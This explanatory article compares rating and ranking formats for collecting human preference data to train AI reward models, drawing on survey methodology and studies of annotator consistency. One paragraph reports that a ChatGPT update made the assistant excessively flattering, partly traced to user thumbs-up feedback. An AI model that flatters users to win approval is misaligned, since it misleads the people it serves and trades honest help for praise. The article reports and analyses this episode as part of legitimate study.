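# Rating versus ranking in preference data: which format captures what annotators value

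## What annotators are asked, and how their answers become training data

Preference data is a collection of human judgments that developers use to train an AI model to give answers people favour. It matters most for language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which first learn to continue text from a vast body of writing and need further training to become useful assistants. Developers can write programs to check answers for some tasks, such as arithmetic or coding, but not to check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. They therefore show candidate answers to annotators, people paid or asked to judge model outputs, and train the model on those judgments. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this approach is practical because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves.

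Annotators can score answers one at a time or compare them with each other. Survey researchers have studied the same choice since the 1970s in questions about people's values. They found that the format affects both the mistakes respondents make and the values that appear in the data.

### One prompt, five formats

Suppose a user writes, "A friend asked what I thought of her first novel. I found it dull. What should I tell her?" A model produces three answers. Answer A advises saying plainly that the book dragged and naming the chapters where it did. Answer B advises starting with what worked and then mentioning the slow pace. Answer C advises telling the friend the book was wonderful. An annotator who likes B best might respond as follows.

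| Format | Question to the annotator | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good is this answer, from 1 to 7? (asked three times) | A: 5, B: 6, C: 3 |
| Pairwise comparison | Which is better, A or B? | B |
| Full ranking | What is the order, from best to worst? | B, A, C |
| Best-and-worst pick | Which is best, and which is worst? | Best B, worst C |
| Choice with a strength label | Which is better, A or B, and by how much? | B, slightly |

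Picking the best and worst of three candidates gives their full order. With five candidates, it gives the order for seven of the ten possible pairs and leaves the middle three unordered.

The ranking B, A, C carries ordinal information, which shows which answers are better. The ratings of 6, 5 and 3 also carry cardinal information, which shows how much better. The annotator rated B one point above A, and A two points above C. The rating of 3 also places C below the middle of the scale, whereas a ranking doesn't show whether even the top answer is good. Lambert makes the same point about training data, where the chosen answer is often not correct but only better than the alternatives on the screen. The gaps between ratings can be compared only if the annotator treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 5 to 6. Pooling ratings from several annotators also requires that one person's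 5 mean roughly what another's does.

A strength label records how much better one answer is than the other, but not how good either answer is. The two kinds of judgment are easy to confuse because practitioners use "Likert scale" both for a 1 to 5 rating of one answer and for a five-step choice running from "A much better" to "B much better". Both are stored as a single integer, so a reader of a data set has to find out whether that integer describes an answer or a pair.

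### Fitting a reward to ratings

Training involves far more answers than annotators could read, so developers use annotators' judgments to train a second model, called a reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, which guides the assistant's training.

Ratings give the reward model a target to hit. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and pairwise choices on the same answers and trained a reward model on each. For the ratings they rescaled the 1 to 7 scores to run from 0 to 1 and minimised the squared error:

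loss = (σ(f) − a)²

Here a is the rescaled rating, f is the raw output of the reward model, and σ(f) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With even spacing, the annotator's 6 for answer B becomes 5/6, or 0.83. If the reward model currently outputs 0.4, then σ(0.4) is 0.60, the error is 0.23 and the loss is about 0.055. Training raises the output towards 1.61, where the loss is zero. The 5 for answer A gives a target output of 0.69, and the 3 for answer C gives −0.69.

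If one annotator rates an answer 7 and another rates it 3, the squared-error loss is lowest at 5, a score neither annotator gave.

Some developers train reward models to predict scores directly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) did this with a five-point scale in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA. One version of their model predicted only helpfulness, while another predicted separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

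### Fitting a reward to choices

A pairwise choice contains no number to aim at. The usual remedy is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal rewards give each response a probability of one half. Suppose the reward model gives B a reward of 1.5 and A a reward of 0.5. By the formula, the probability that an annotator prefers B is then 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. Our annotator chose B, so the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen A, it would have been 1.31. Training then raises the reward of the chosen response relative to the other, and the adjustment is larger when the model assigned that choice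 a lower probability.

The formula converts the share of annotators who choose each option into a difference in reward. If eight annotators in ten choose B over A, the best-fitting gap between the rewards is log(8/2), or 1.39. If six in ten choose B, the gap is 0.41. The output looks cardinal even though the input is purely ordinal, but there are serious objections to inferring strength of preference from how often people choose something.

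The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every reward would change nothing. A reward model trained on choices therefore has no natural zero, while one trained on ratings takes its zero from the rating scale. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set a zero by shifting the rewards so that answers written by their annotators averaged 0.

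To turn a ranking into training data, developers split it into pairs. A ranking of k answers contains k(k−1)/2 of them, so the ranking B, A, C gives B over A, B over C, and A over C. If C has a reward of −0.5, the three losses are 0.31, 0.13 and 0.31, and their average is 0.25. Four answers give six pairs and nine answers give 36, but the pairs are not independent, since each answer appears in k−1 of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it learned the particular examples at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without this averaging, prompts with more answers would dominate the training because they generate more pairs. A nine-answer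 prompt would count six times as much as a four-answer one.

Developers have to change the loss formula to use strength labels, or else discard them. Wang and colleagues coded "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 2 and 3, and tried two ways of using the number. The first subtracts it from the reward gap, so a "much better" answer has to score much higher than the other before the loss becomes small. The second multiplies the loss by it, as if the annotator had made the same choice three times for "much better". For a gap of 1 and the label "much better", the plain loss is 0.31, the multiplied loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead treats "slightly better" as a claim that 75% of people would prefer the answer. The loss is then lowest at a reward gap of 1.10, whereas the plain loss for a single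 choice keeps falling as the gap widens.

How much the size of the reward matters depends on how the developer uses it. Bansal and colleagues had the model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, which uses only the order of the rewards. Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to raise its average reward. The distances between rewards also matter in this method, because a large gain on one prompt can outweigh small losses on several others.

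### What developers collect

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the data for the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. The contractors also rated overall quality from 1 to 7, but the researchers used those ratings to evaluate models and trained the reward model on the rankings. The researchers acknowledged that the result mostly reflected their contractors' preferences and their own, not "human values" in any broader sense.

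Other developers asked for more detail and then used little of it. According to Lambert, Anthropic's early work on Claude had annotators compare two answers on an eight-step scale, then reduced each comparison to a winner and a loser for training. Meta collected four levels of preference strength for Llama 3. According to Liu and colleagues, it then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the rest. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert says that in 2026 almost everyone still trains on pairwise choices and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

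Ratings have returned in the form of user feedback. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer are a two-point rating scale, used by the product's users instead of paid annotators. In April 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses these signals to teach its models how to apply its written principles. It later disclosed that the update had added thumbs data as an extra reward signal. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the flattery, so the episode is weak evidence against ratings as such. OpenAI also shows some users two answers side by side when it tests a new model, so it collects both ratings and comparisons from its users.

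Anthropic reports less about format. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, a model it released in July 2026, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. The phrase suggests choosing between answers but doesn't specify how many answers a worker sees or whether the worker marks how strong the preference is. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) confirms that the model's reinforcement learning used preference data, and adds that training may also include chats that users rated with a thumbs up or down.

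The larger change is that some developers now ask people for far fewer judgments. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it has dropped the conventional reward model. For tasks that a program cannot check, the model being trained also scores the answers, using rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. DeepSeek still uses human annotations, but only a "minimal set". One laboratory's report does not establish what the rest of the industry does, and Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown. Still, *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers cannot be checked.

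A rubric splits a rating into smaller ones, one for each criterion. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. For the question about the novel, a developer might give honesty a weight of 0.5, kindness 0.3 and practical use 0.2. If answer A is honest and useful but unkind, it scores 0.7. If B is honest and kind but too vague to act on, it scores 0.8. Swapping the last two weights would put A ahead. An annotator choosing between A and B makes that trade-off case by case, without stating it, while whoever writes a rubric makes it once, in advance, for every answer the rubric covers.

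Researchers who use an AI judge still have to choose whether to ask it for ratings or rankings. Bansal and colleagues collected both from human annotators and from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. They converted each pair of ratings into the choice it implied and compared that with the choice made directly. The two disagreed in 58% of the human comparisons and 59.4% of the model's, counting a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a disagreement.

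Suppose annotators rate the blunt answer A at 6 and the gentler answer B at 5, yet choose B when they see both together. A reward model fitted to the ratings will score A higher, while one fitted to the choices will score B higher. Each model can match its own data perfectly, but assistants trained with them will give the user different advice about the friend's novel. The developer then has to decide which of the two preferences to train the assistant on.

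## Deciding what counts as a considered judgment, and how to test for it

When ratings and choices disagree, the developer has to decide what an annotator's response should represent before deciding which format to train on. Collecting more of both won't settle which to use. Research in political science and psychology makes it hard to defend the simplest view, that annotators already hold preferences about the answers and a good format records them without distortion.

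### Missing opinions and improvised ones

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse examined a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart, but they matched about equally well. Converse proposed that the people who switched had no position on the issue and picked a side more or less at random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

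Under this model, asking the same question twice misses about half of the people who are guessing, because someone guessing between two sides will pick the same one again half the time. If 20 of 100 respondents switch, about 40 were guessing, and 20 of those guessers gave the same answer both times.

*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 study of the same panel, rejected the conclusion that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans held real attitudes. It treated an attitude as allowing some variation in a person's answers, so a changed answer need not mean the person has no attitude. An annotator who finds two responses almost equally good may likewise choose differently on different days.

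In "The Construction of Preference" (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued more broadly that people often have no ready-made preference to report. They assemble one when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, and the question influences which ones do. People respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, though the two are equivalent. The response format can matter too. For example, people may choose one option but put a higher number on the other.

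A judgment made on the spot can still be a good one. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which moral judgments a theory of justice should fit. He called these considered judgments, and excluded those that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. People can still revise the remaining judgments by comparing them with general principles and adjusting one or the other until they agree.

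For preference data, a considered judgment is one that the annotator would stand by after reflecting carefully on the question. The annotator need not have had any view about dull first novels before the task began. Rawls was writing about justice, so extending the idea to judgments of chatbot answers is a choice, but it gives the developer a target other than whatever the annotator happened to click.

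### Two definitions of a value

Even a perfectly considered judgment could be either a rating or a ranking, depending on how values are defined. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined values as "conceptions of the desirable". The psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of acting or living is "personally preferable to an opposite or converse mode". *Two of a kind* (Moors, Vriens and colleagues, 2016) connects these definitions to the choice of format. Kluckhohn's implies ratings, because a person can find honesty and kindness equally desirable. Researchers who follow Rokeach prefer rankings, because they take a value to be a priority over something else.

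Taken literally, Rokeach's definition doesn't require people to rank different values, because it only compares each value with its opposite. For example, it compares honesty with dishonesty, and almost everyone prefers honesty. The case for ranking depends on Rokeach's further idea that people order their values by importance and use that order to decide what to do when two values conflict.

The definitions lead to different readings of the same data. Suppose a respondent rates both honesty and kindness 7 out of 7. That may be a complete and sincere answer on Kluckhohn's view, but on Rokeach's it leaves out what the researcher wanted to know. Moors and colleagues see a consensus among researchers that ranking fits the idea of a value better, although most surveys use ratings because they are easier to analyse. They also warn against treating uniformly high ratings as an error, since people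 who rate every aspect of work as important may simply think that work is important.

The right definition depends on the purpose. To choose one reply about the novel, an assistant needs a judgment about whether honesty or kindness should take priority. A developer deciding whether either reply is good enough to send needs an absolute judgment. The survey dispute was about abstract values, though, so applying it to judgments of particular texts is an inference.

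### Four tests

Researchers cannot observe a considered judgment directly, but they can check for four properties it should have. It should be stable when they repeat the question, stay stable when they reword it, predict the person's other attitudes or behaviour, and hold up when the person reflects on it.

Retests are the easiest of these to run. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 82 people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients recurred. Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial pairs.

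Judgments of AI answers may be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. With only ten participants, these estimates are imprecise.

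A person can also pass a retest merely because of a response style, a habit of using the scale in a certain way whatever the question. Someone who gives nearly every answer a 6 will probably do so again next week. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, ran into this problem with 1,500 participants who rated answers from 21 language models. When one participant consistently gave higher scores than another, the researchers could not tell from their data whether the two used the scale differently or the models really served the second participant worse.

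Annotators can also interpret the question differently from one another, even when each is consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again, no rating moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

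An annotator who answers differently on a retest hasn't necessarily made a mistake. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which preferences an AI system should follow when a person's moral views have changed. Without the annotator's reasons, researchers can't tell from two different answers whether the annotator learned something or guessed both times.

A wording test asks the same question in different words and checks whether the answer changes. The scale counts as part of the wording. Krosnick (1999) reports in *Survey Research* that changing the numbers on a rating scale, such as relabeling 0 to 10 as −5 to +5, can shift people's answers because they read meaning into the numbers. The test can't catch an annotator who gives everything a 50, since that answer never changes. It also depends on the researcher's judgment that two wordings mean the same thing, and respondents may reasonably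 disagree.

The prediction test is hard to interpret because the same stated priorities can pass or fail depending on how the researcher measures behaviour. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the PRISM data to check whether people's stated priorities predicted their ratings. Participants had first reported how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Those who prioritised a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but did not favour answers that scored higher on measures of that quality computed from the text.

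Being able to predict a person's ratings doesn't show that the person endorses the judgment behind them. Chen and colleagues found that ratings were associated at least as strongly with features the survey never mentioned, such as length and formatting, as with the text measures of the qualities it did mention. An annotator's habit of preferring long answers could predict their future ratings very well, yet they might disown it. Response styles are also a problem, because a person who scores everything high will produce ratings that correlate with each other.

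Reflection comes closest to the definition of a considered judgment and is the hardest of the four to test. One simple test is to ask people to confirm their choice. Boerstler and colleagues did this in the study with 82 participants. After each choice, a window showed which patient was about to receive the kidney and let participants go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the controversial pairs where they often chose differently in another session. People evidently reflect little when they confirm a choice a moment after making it.

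Asking annotators for reasons demands more thought, but even a fluent justification may be invented after the fact. Chen and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Johansson and others in which people explained choices they had not made. With longer deliberation, a persuasive argument could also change an annotator's judgment, which is an improvement only if the argument is sound.

### The tests applied to two AI datasets

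*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply these ideas to preference data. It argues that developers should find out whether annotators' responses are real preferences before deciding how to combine them. Its evidence comes from two existing datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In PRISM, participants scored AI answers by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100.

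Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

The researchers chose a threshold of 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences in an annotator's scores. If such differences followed a bell curve centred on zero, about a third would exceed one standard deviation whatever their cause. In a wider pool of PluriHarms pairs, raising the threshold from one standard deviation to two cut the inconsistent share from 31.0% to 14.7%. That is still far more than the 5% a bell curve would give, so some large swings remain to be explained.

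Some of the pairs were also less alike than the headline figures suggest. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests. Li and colleagues asked a language model for eleven versions of each seed request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and allowed up to two of them into the dataset, so some similar requests may differ in harm by design.

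Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs contained one request that deserved a higher rating, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty. By the rules in their appendix, annotators' ratings on these pairs moved more than 15 points in the expected direction 106 times. The reported total of 240 "inconsistencies" appears to include those responses. If it does, about 44% of the total reflects differences that annotators were supposed to notice.

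The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent offer cleaner evidence. In 16.7% of 281 cases, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated the reactor requests 100 and 0. But the average rating also fell from 79.6 to 64.7 between the two wordings, so annotators as a group may have seen a difference that the researchers did not. One researcher alone decided which requests were equivalent.

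#### Why the median can exceed the pooled rate

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, almost three times the pooled rate of 19.9%. The two figures can differ this much because annotators with more pairs have more influence on the pooled rate but not on the median. Suppose two annotators each have two similar pairs and are inconsistent on one, while a third has 16 pairs and is inconsistent on two. The pooled rate is 4 in 20, or 20%, but the median annotator's rate is 50%.

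There is probably a simpler explanation. The median seems to come from a much larger pool reported in an appendix, which contains 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. PRISM showed participants up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, and the counts reported by Kirk and colleagues imply about 42,000 pairs of competing answers in the whole dataset. If those pairs make up most of the pool, the typical annotator was giving different scores to different answers, which was the task. This is an inference from the counts, but it makes 56.4% a poor measure of how often people contradict themselves.

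#### Sorting the repeated cases

To examine the causes, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 PRISM cases into four types. In each case, a person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt.

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: built on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
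| Measurement artefact: confusion or misreading | 4 (9%) | A reply that repeats the prompt word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

These percentages describe only cases the researchers selected for inconsistency, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues also looked at every case they could find in which one participant scored identical answers, usually because two related models had given the same reply. The scores differed by a median of one point and an average of 5.8.

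The sorting also relied on the researchers' interpretation. They classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and they present the link between content and type as support for their scheme. But they had already assumed in their coding rules that nobody could plausibly have a preference about greetings. Under those rules, an annotator who found a greeting warm one day and tiresome a few days later would be classed as having no attitude.

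Some of the 44 cases may not be retests. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as ratings from different occasions, but several of the prompts, such as a thank-you for helpful advice, clearly come from the middle of a conversation, where PRISM showed two answers from the same model together. When those answers were identical, the participant may have scored them within seconds of each other. Large differences between the two scores would still be odd, but they would suggest careless use of the slider or an attempt to pick a winner more than a change of opinion over time.

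#### The flipped majorities

Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential claim is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms requests. For this, they used a different measure of consistency, dividing the spread of each annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the spread across random sets of requests that the same person had rated. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half.

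The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each request and recording whether most of them rated it above or below 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict flipped for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure probably adds the two, since together they make up 28 of 150 requests, or 18.7%. In that case, removing the less consistent half would flip the verdict for 17 requests, or 11.3%.

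This also does not establish that the remaining annotators are better judges. An annotator who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones within a theme will have a wider spread of ratings than one who rates the whole theme as harmful, and so will look less consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

#### Carelessness and format

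Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain these inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and because they vary with wording and subject matter. They give no figures for the first point. Boerstler and colleagues support it better. They discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check, and still found that participants were unstable on the controversial kidney cases but almost perfectly stable on the easy ones. This rules out random clicking but not low effort, since easy cases take little effort to get right and the median response to a controversial pair took only six or seven seconds.

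PRISM and PluriHarms contain only ratings, so this analysis can't show whether rankings would do better. The kidney study and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* show that choices are unstable too, but a reversed choice and a 15-point shift are different kinds of failure. If an annotator scores the blunt answer 60 and the gentle one 75 on Monday, then 40 and 55 on Friday, both ratings fail the 15-point test but the order stays the same. If the scores instead go from 60 and 62 to 62 and 60, both ratings pass but the order reverses.

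A fair comparison has to test both formats on the same items and separate the effect of changing format from the effect of asking twice. Moors and colleagues did this in their study of work values by questioning respondents twice, two months apart. One group rated both times, one ranked both times, and two switched formats.

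## How rating scales go wrong: satisficing, response styles and acquiescence

Such a comparison can show how much two formats disagree, but explaining the disagreement requires an account of how people answer questions. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divided this process into four steps. Respondents interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, use them to form a judgment, and match that judgment to one of the available answers.

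Suppose an annotator is rating answer B, the gentle reply about the friend's novel, from 1 to 7. The annotator first decides what "good" means here, which could mean honest or kind, and then recalls giving or receiving such advice. Next, the annotator weighs B's tact against its vagueness and concludes that it is fairly good. The scale matters only at the last step, when the annotator has to turn "fairly good" into a 5 or a 6. Haste can cause errors at any of the four steps, and even two careful annotators who reach the same judgment can choose different numbers.

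### Satisficing

Krosnick says respondents are optimising when they carry out all four steps thoroughly. Few people keep that up through a long questionnaire. The alternative is satisficing, or giving an answer that is good enough to move on. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, and *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) applied it to surveys.

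In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps, but less carefully. The annotator skims answer B, goes with their first thought and picks a number that is roughly right. Some weak satisficers may accept the first scale point that seems reasonable, which would explain why points near the start of a scale tend to get extra answers. In strong satisficing, people skip the second and third steps. The annotator sees a fluent, polite paragraph and gives it a 5 without considering whether the advice is any good. Most satisficing falls between these extremes.

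Krosnick expects satisficing to increase with the difficulty of the task and to decrease with the respondent's ability and motivation. Obscure wording, distractions and a fast pace make the task harder. Respondents are more able if they have practice thinking about the topic or have already formed a view on it. Their motivation depends partly on whether they care about the topic and believe the survey will do some good, and it falls as they tire.

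By this account, developers should worry most about the ratings tired annotators give to long technical answers outside their field. This is an inference from surveys, and pay may affect how carefully annotators work. An annotator paid a fixed sum per answer has a reason to hurry that a survey volunteer lacks, though one who could lose the job over poor work also has a reason to be careful.

Training may also affect how people use a rating scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, contrast annotators with the people who mark essays for large testing companies. Those companies train their markers thoroughly and keep many of them for years, and some research has found few large differences between markers in how they use the scale. AI developers often recruit annotators through crowdsourcing sites or for short projects, so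 they can't assume their annotators will be as consistent.

Krosnick reports that offering a "no opinion" option in surveys does not make the remaining answers more reliable. Some people choose it to avoid work, and others because they feel torn. When researchers pressed people who chose it for an answer, the answers were valid and predicted other things about them. A "can't judge" button for annotators could therefore discard real judgments along with empty ones.

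### Identical ratings

Strong satisficers can complete a rating scale with little effort by picking one reasonable number and giving it to every item. In Krosnick's example, a respondent rates equality, freedom and happiness all as very important. Survey researchers call this non-differentiation or straightlining.

Non-differentiation, or giving nearly the same rating to every item, occurs where satisficing theory predicts. Krosnick cites studies in which it was more common among people with less education and towards the end of a questionnaire, and especially marked among people with low verbal ability. The most direct evidence comes from Krosnick and Duane Alwin's 1988 analysis of values data from the 1980 General Social Survey. Once they removed the people who had barely distinguished between the values, the ratings were as valid as the rankings. This suggests that much of the harm to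 validity came from some respondents rather than the scale itself.

Non-differentiation shrinks the gaps between answers. If half the annotators rate A, B and C at 5, 6 and 3, and the other half give all three a 6, the averages are 5.5, 6 and 4.5. The order stays the same, but the gap between B and C falls from 3 points to 1.5. The order can also change if different people rate different answers. C would score higher than A if a careful annotator gave A a 5 and a careless one, who gives every answer a 6, rated C.

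Non-differentiation also distorts data when annotators rate several qualities at once. An annotator who gives an answer 6 for correctness, 6 for coherence and 6 for helpfulness makes the three look more closely related than they are. Krosnick reports this pattern in surveys, where rating questions correlate more strongly with each other when they are moved towards the end of a questionnaire.

#### Detecting it from the variance

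Researchers usually check for identical ratings by calculating the variance of a person's ratings, the average squared distance from that person's mean. Five ratings of 6 have a variance of 0. Changing one of them to a 7 raises the variance to 0.16, while ratings of 2, 6, 7, 3 and 5 have a variance of 3.44. Because researchers usually want to catch nearly identical ratings too, they have to choose a cut-off above zero.

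Low variance can also reflect honest answers, as Moors and colleagues warned about uniformly high ratings. Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, show that better questions can even increase the number of identical answers. Their main example is five statements about life satisfaction, each with six possible answers, from a large American survey. In 2006, 1,198 respondents, or 16.4%, gave the same answer to all five.

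To see how many identical answers attentive people would give, Reuning and Plutzer simulated respondents who never satisficed. The simulation multiplied each person's true satisfaction by 0.8, added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7, and recorded the top answer if the total was above 1. By this formula, someone whose true satisfaction is 2, well above average, chooses the top answer to any one question 80% of the time and to all five 34% of the time. If clearer questions halved the random error, that person would choose the top answer to all five 80% of the time.

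Deleting everyone whose ratings vary little can therefore remove some of the most accurate respondents. Reuning and Plutzer found that removing honest straightliners could substantially bias the estimated relationships between satisfaction and other variables. Deleting low-variance respondents would also remove a disproportionate number of less educated people if the findings about education carry over to annotators.

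A fairer check compares annotators who rated the same answers. If four of them give a batch scores ranging from 2 to 7 and a fifth gives every answer a 6, the fifth's ratings are worth checking. The developer can also plant a plainly bad answer, such as a reply about the wrong book. Anyone who gives that a 6 probably did not read it. A weak satisficer would still pass this check, and someone who clicked at random would pass the variance test, since random clicks are spread widely.

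Identical ratings can be hard to interpret. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a dataset of AI summaries in which human annotators gave the top score of 5 in 89% of ratings for consistency and 88% for fluency, but only 25% for coherence and 22% for relevance. If annotators had been clicking 5 by default, all four figures should have been high. It is more likely that most of the summaries were fluent and consistent, or that the scale could not distinguish good from excellent.

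### Lenient, extreme and midpoint raters

An annotator can take every step with care and still use the numbers differently from everyone else. A simple model of these response styles is:

rating = a + b × judgment + error

Here the judgment is what the person thinks of the answer, on the same 1 to 7 scale, and the error is random. The value of a shifts all of a person's ratings up or down, while b spreads them out or squeezes them together. The table leaves out the error.

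| Style | a | b | Judgments of 2, 4 and 6 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 0 | 1 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Lenient | 1 | 1 | 3, 5, 7 |
| Extreme | −2 | 1.5 | 1, 4, 7 |
| Midpoint | 2 | 0.5 | 3, 4, 5 |

All four people put the answers in the same order. Response styles do their damage when researchers compare or average numbers from different people.

Suppose annotator 1 would give answer X a 7 and answer Y a 6, while annotator 2, who is harsher, would give X a 5 and Y a 3. Both prefer X. If both rate both answers, X wins by an average of 6 to 4.5. But if annotator 1 rates only Y and annotator 2 rates only X, Y wins by 6 to 5. Randomly assigning many annotators to each answer would tend to even out differences in harshness. With only one or two per answer, one answer can easily get more lenient annotators than the other by chance.

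#### What centring repairs

Centring subtracts each person's average rating from each of their ratings, which removes a. When both annotators rate both answers, annotator 1's scores become +0.5 for X and −0.5 for Y, and annotator 2's become +1 and −1. When each rates only one answer, centring turns both scores into 0, so the scores can't be used to compare the answers.

The developer could instead centre each rating on the annotator's average over other work. If annotator 1 averages 6.2 and annotator 2 averages 4, Y scores −0.2 and X scores +1, so X correctly wins. This works only if both annotators received answers of similar quality. Suppose they use the scale identically, but one judges a strong model whose answers deserve a 6 on average and the other a weak model whose answers deserve a 4. Centring would then turn a 6 for the strong model into 0 and a 5 for the weak model into +1, so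 the worse answer would win.

Centring, which subtracts each annotator's mean rating, doesn't correct for differences in how widely annotators spread their ratings. Suppose two annotators give X a 5 and Y a 4, while a third gives X a 1 and Y a 7. The averages are 3.67 for X and 5 for Y, so Y wins although two of the three annotators prefer X. Centring changes the averages to −0.67 and +0.67, but Y still leads by the same margin.

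Whether that is a mistake depends on what the third annotator meant. The 1 and the 7 could reflect an extreme response style, or X could contain something this person has good reason to find appalling. The person's other ratings are the best evidence. Someone who also gives 1s and 7s to greetings that barely differ probably has an extreme style. If the person usually stays between 3 and 6, a 1 deserves more attention.

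Developers can adjust for this by dividing each person's centred ratings by the standard deviation of all their ratings. If the standard deviation is 0.8 for each of the first two annotators, their one-point preferences for X count as 1.25 each, or 2.5 together. If the third annotator uses only 1 and 7, in equal numbers, their standard deviation is 3 and their six-point preference for Y counts as 2, so X wins. If the third annotator's standard deviation is 1.5 instead, the same preference counts as 4 and Y wins.

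The division assumes that all annotators feel equally strongly overall about the answers they rate. An annotator who truly loves or hates most of them would lose influence by rating them honestly. A researcher can't tell from the ratings alone whether this is happening, because a large b and strong judgments produce the same numbers.

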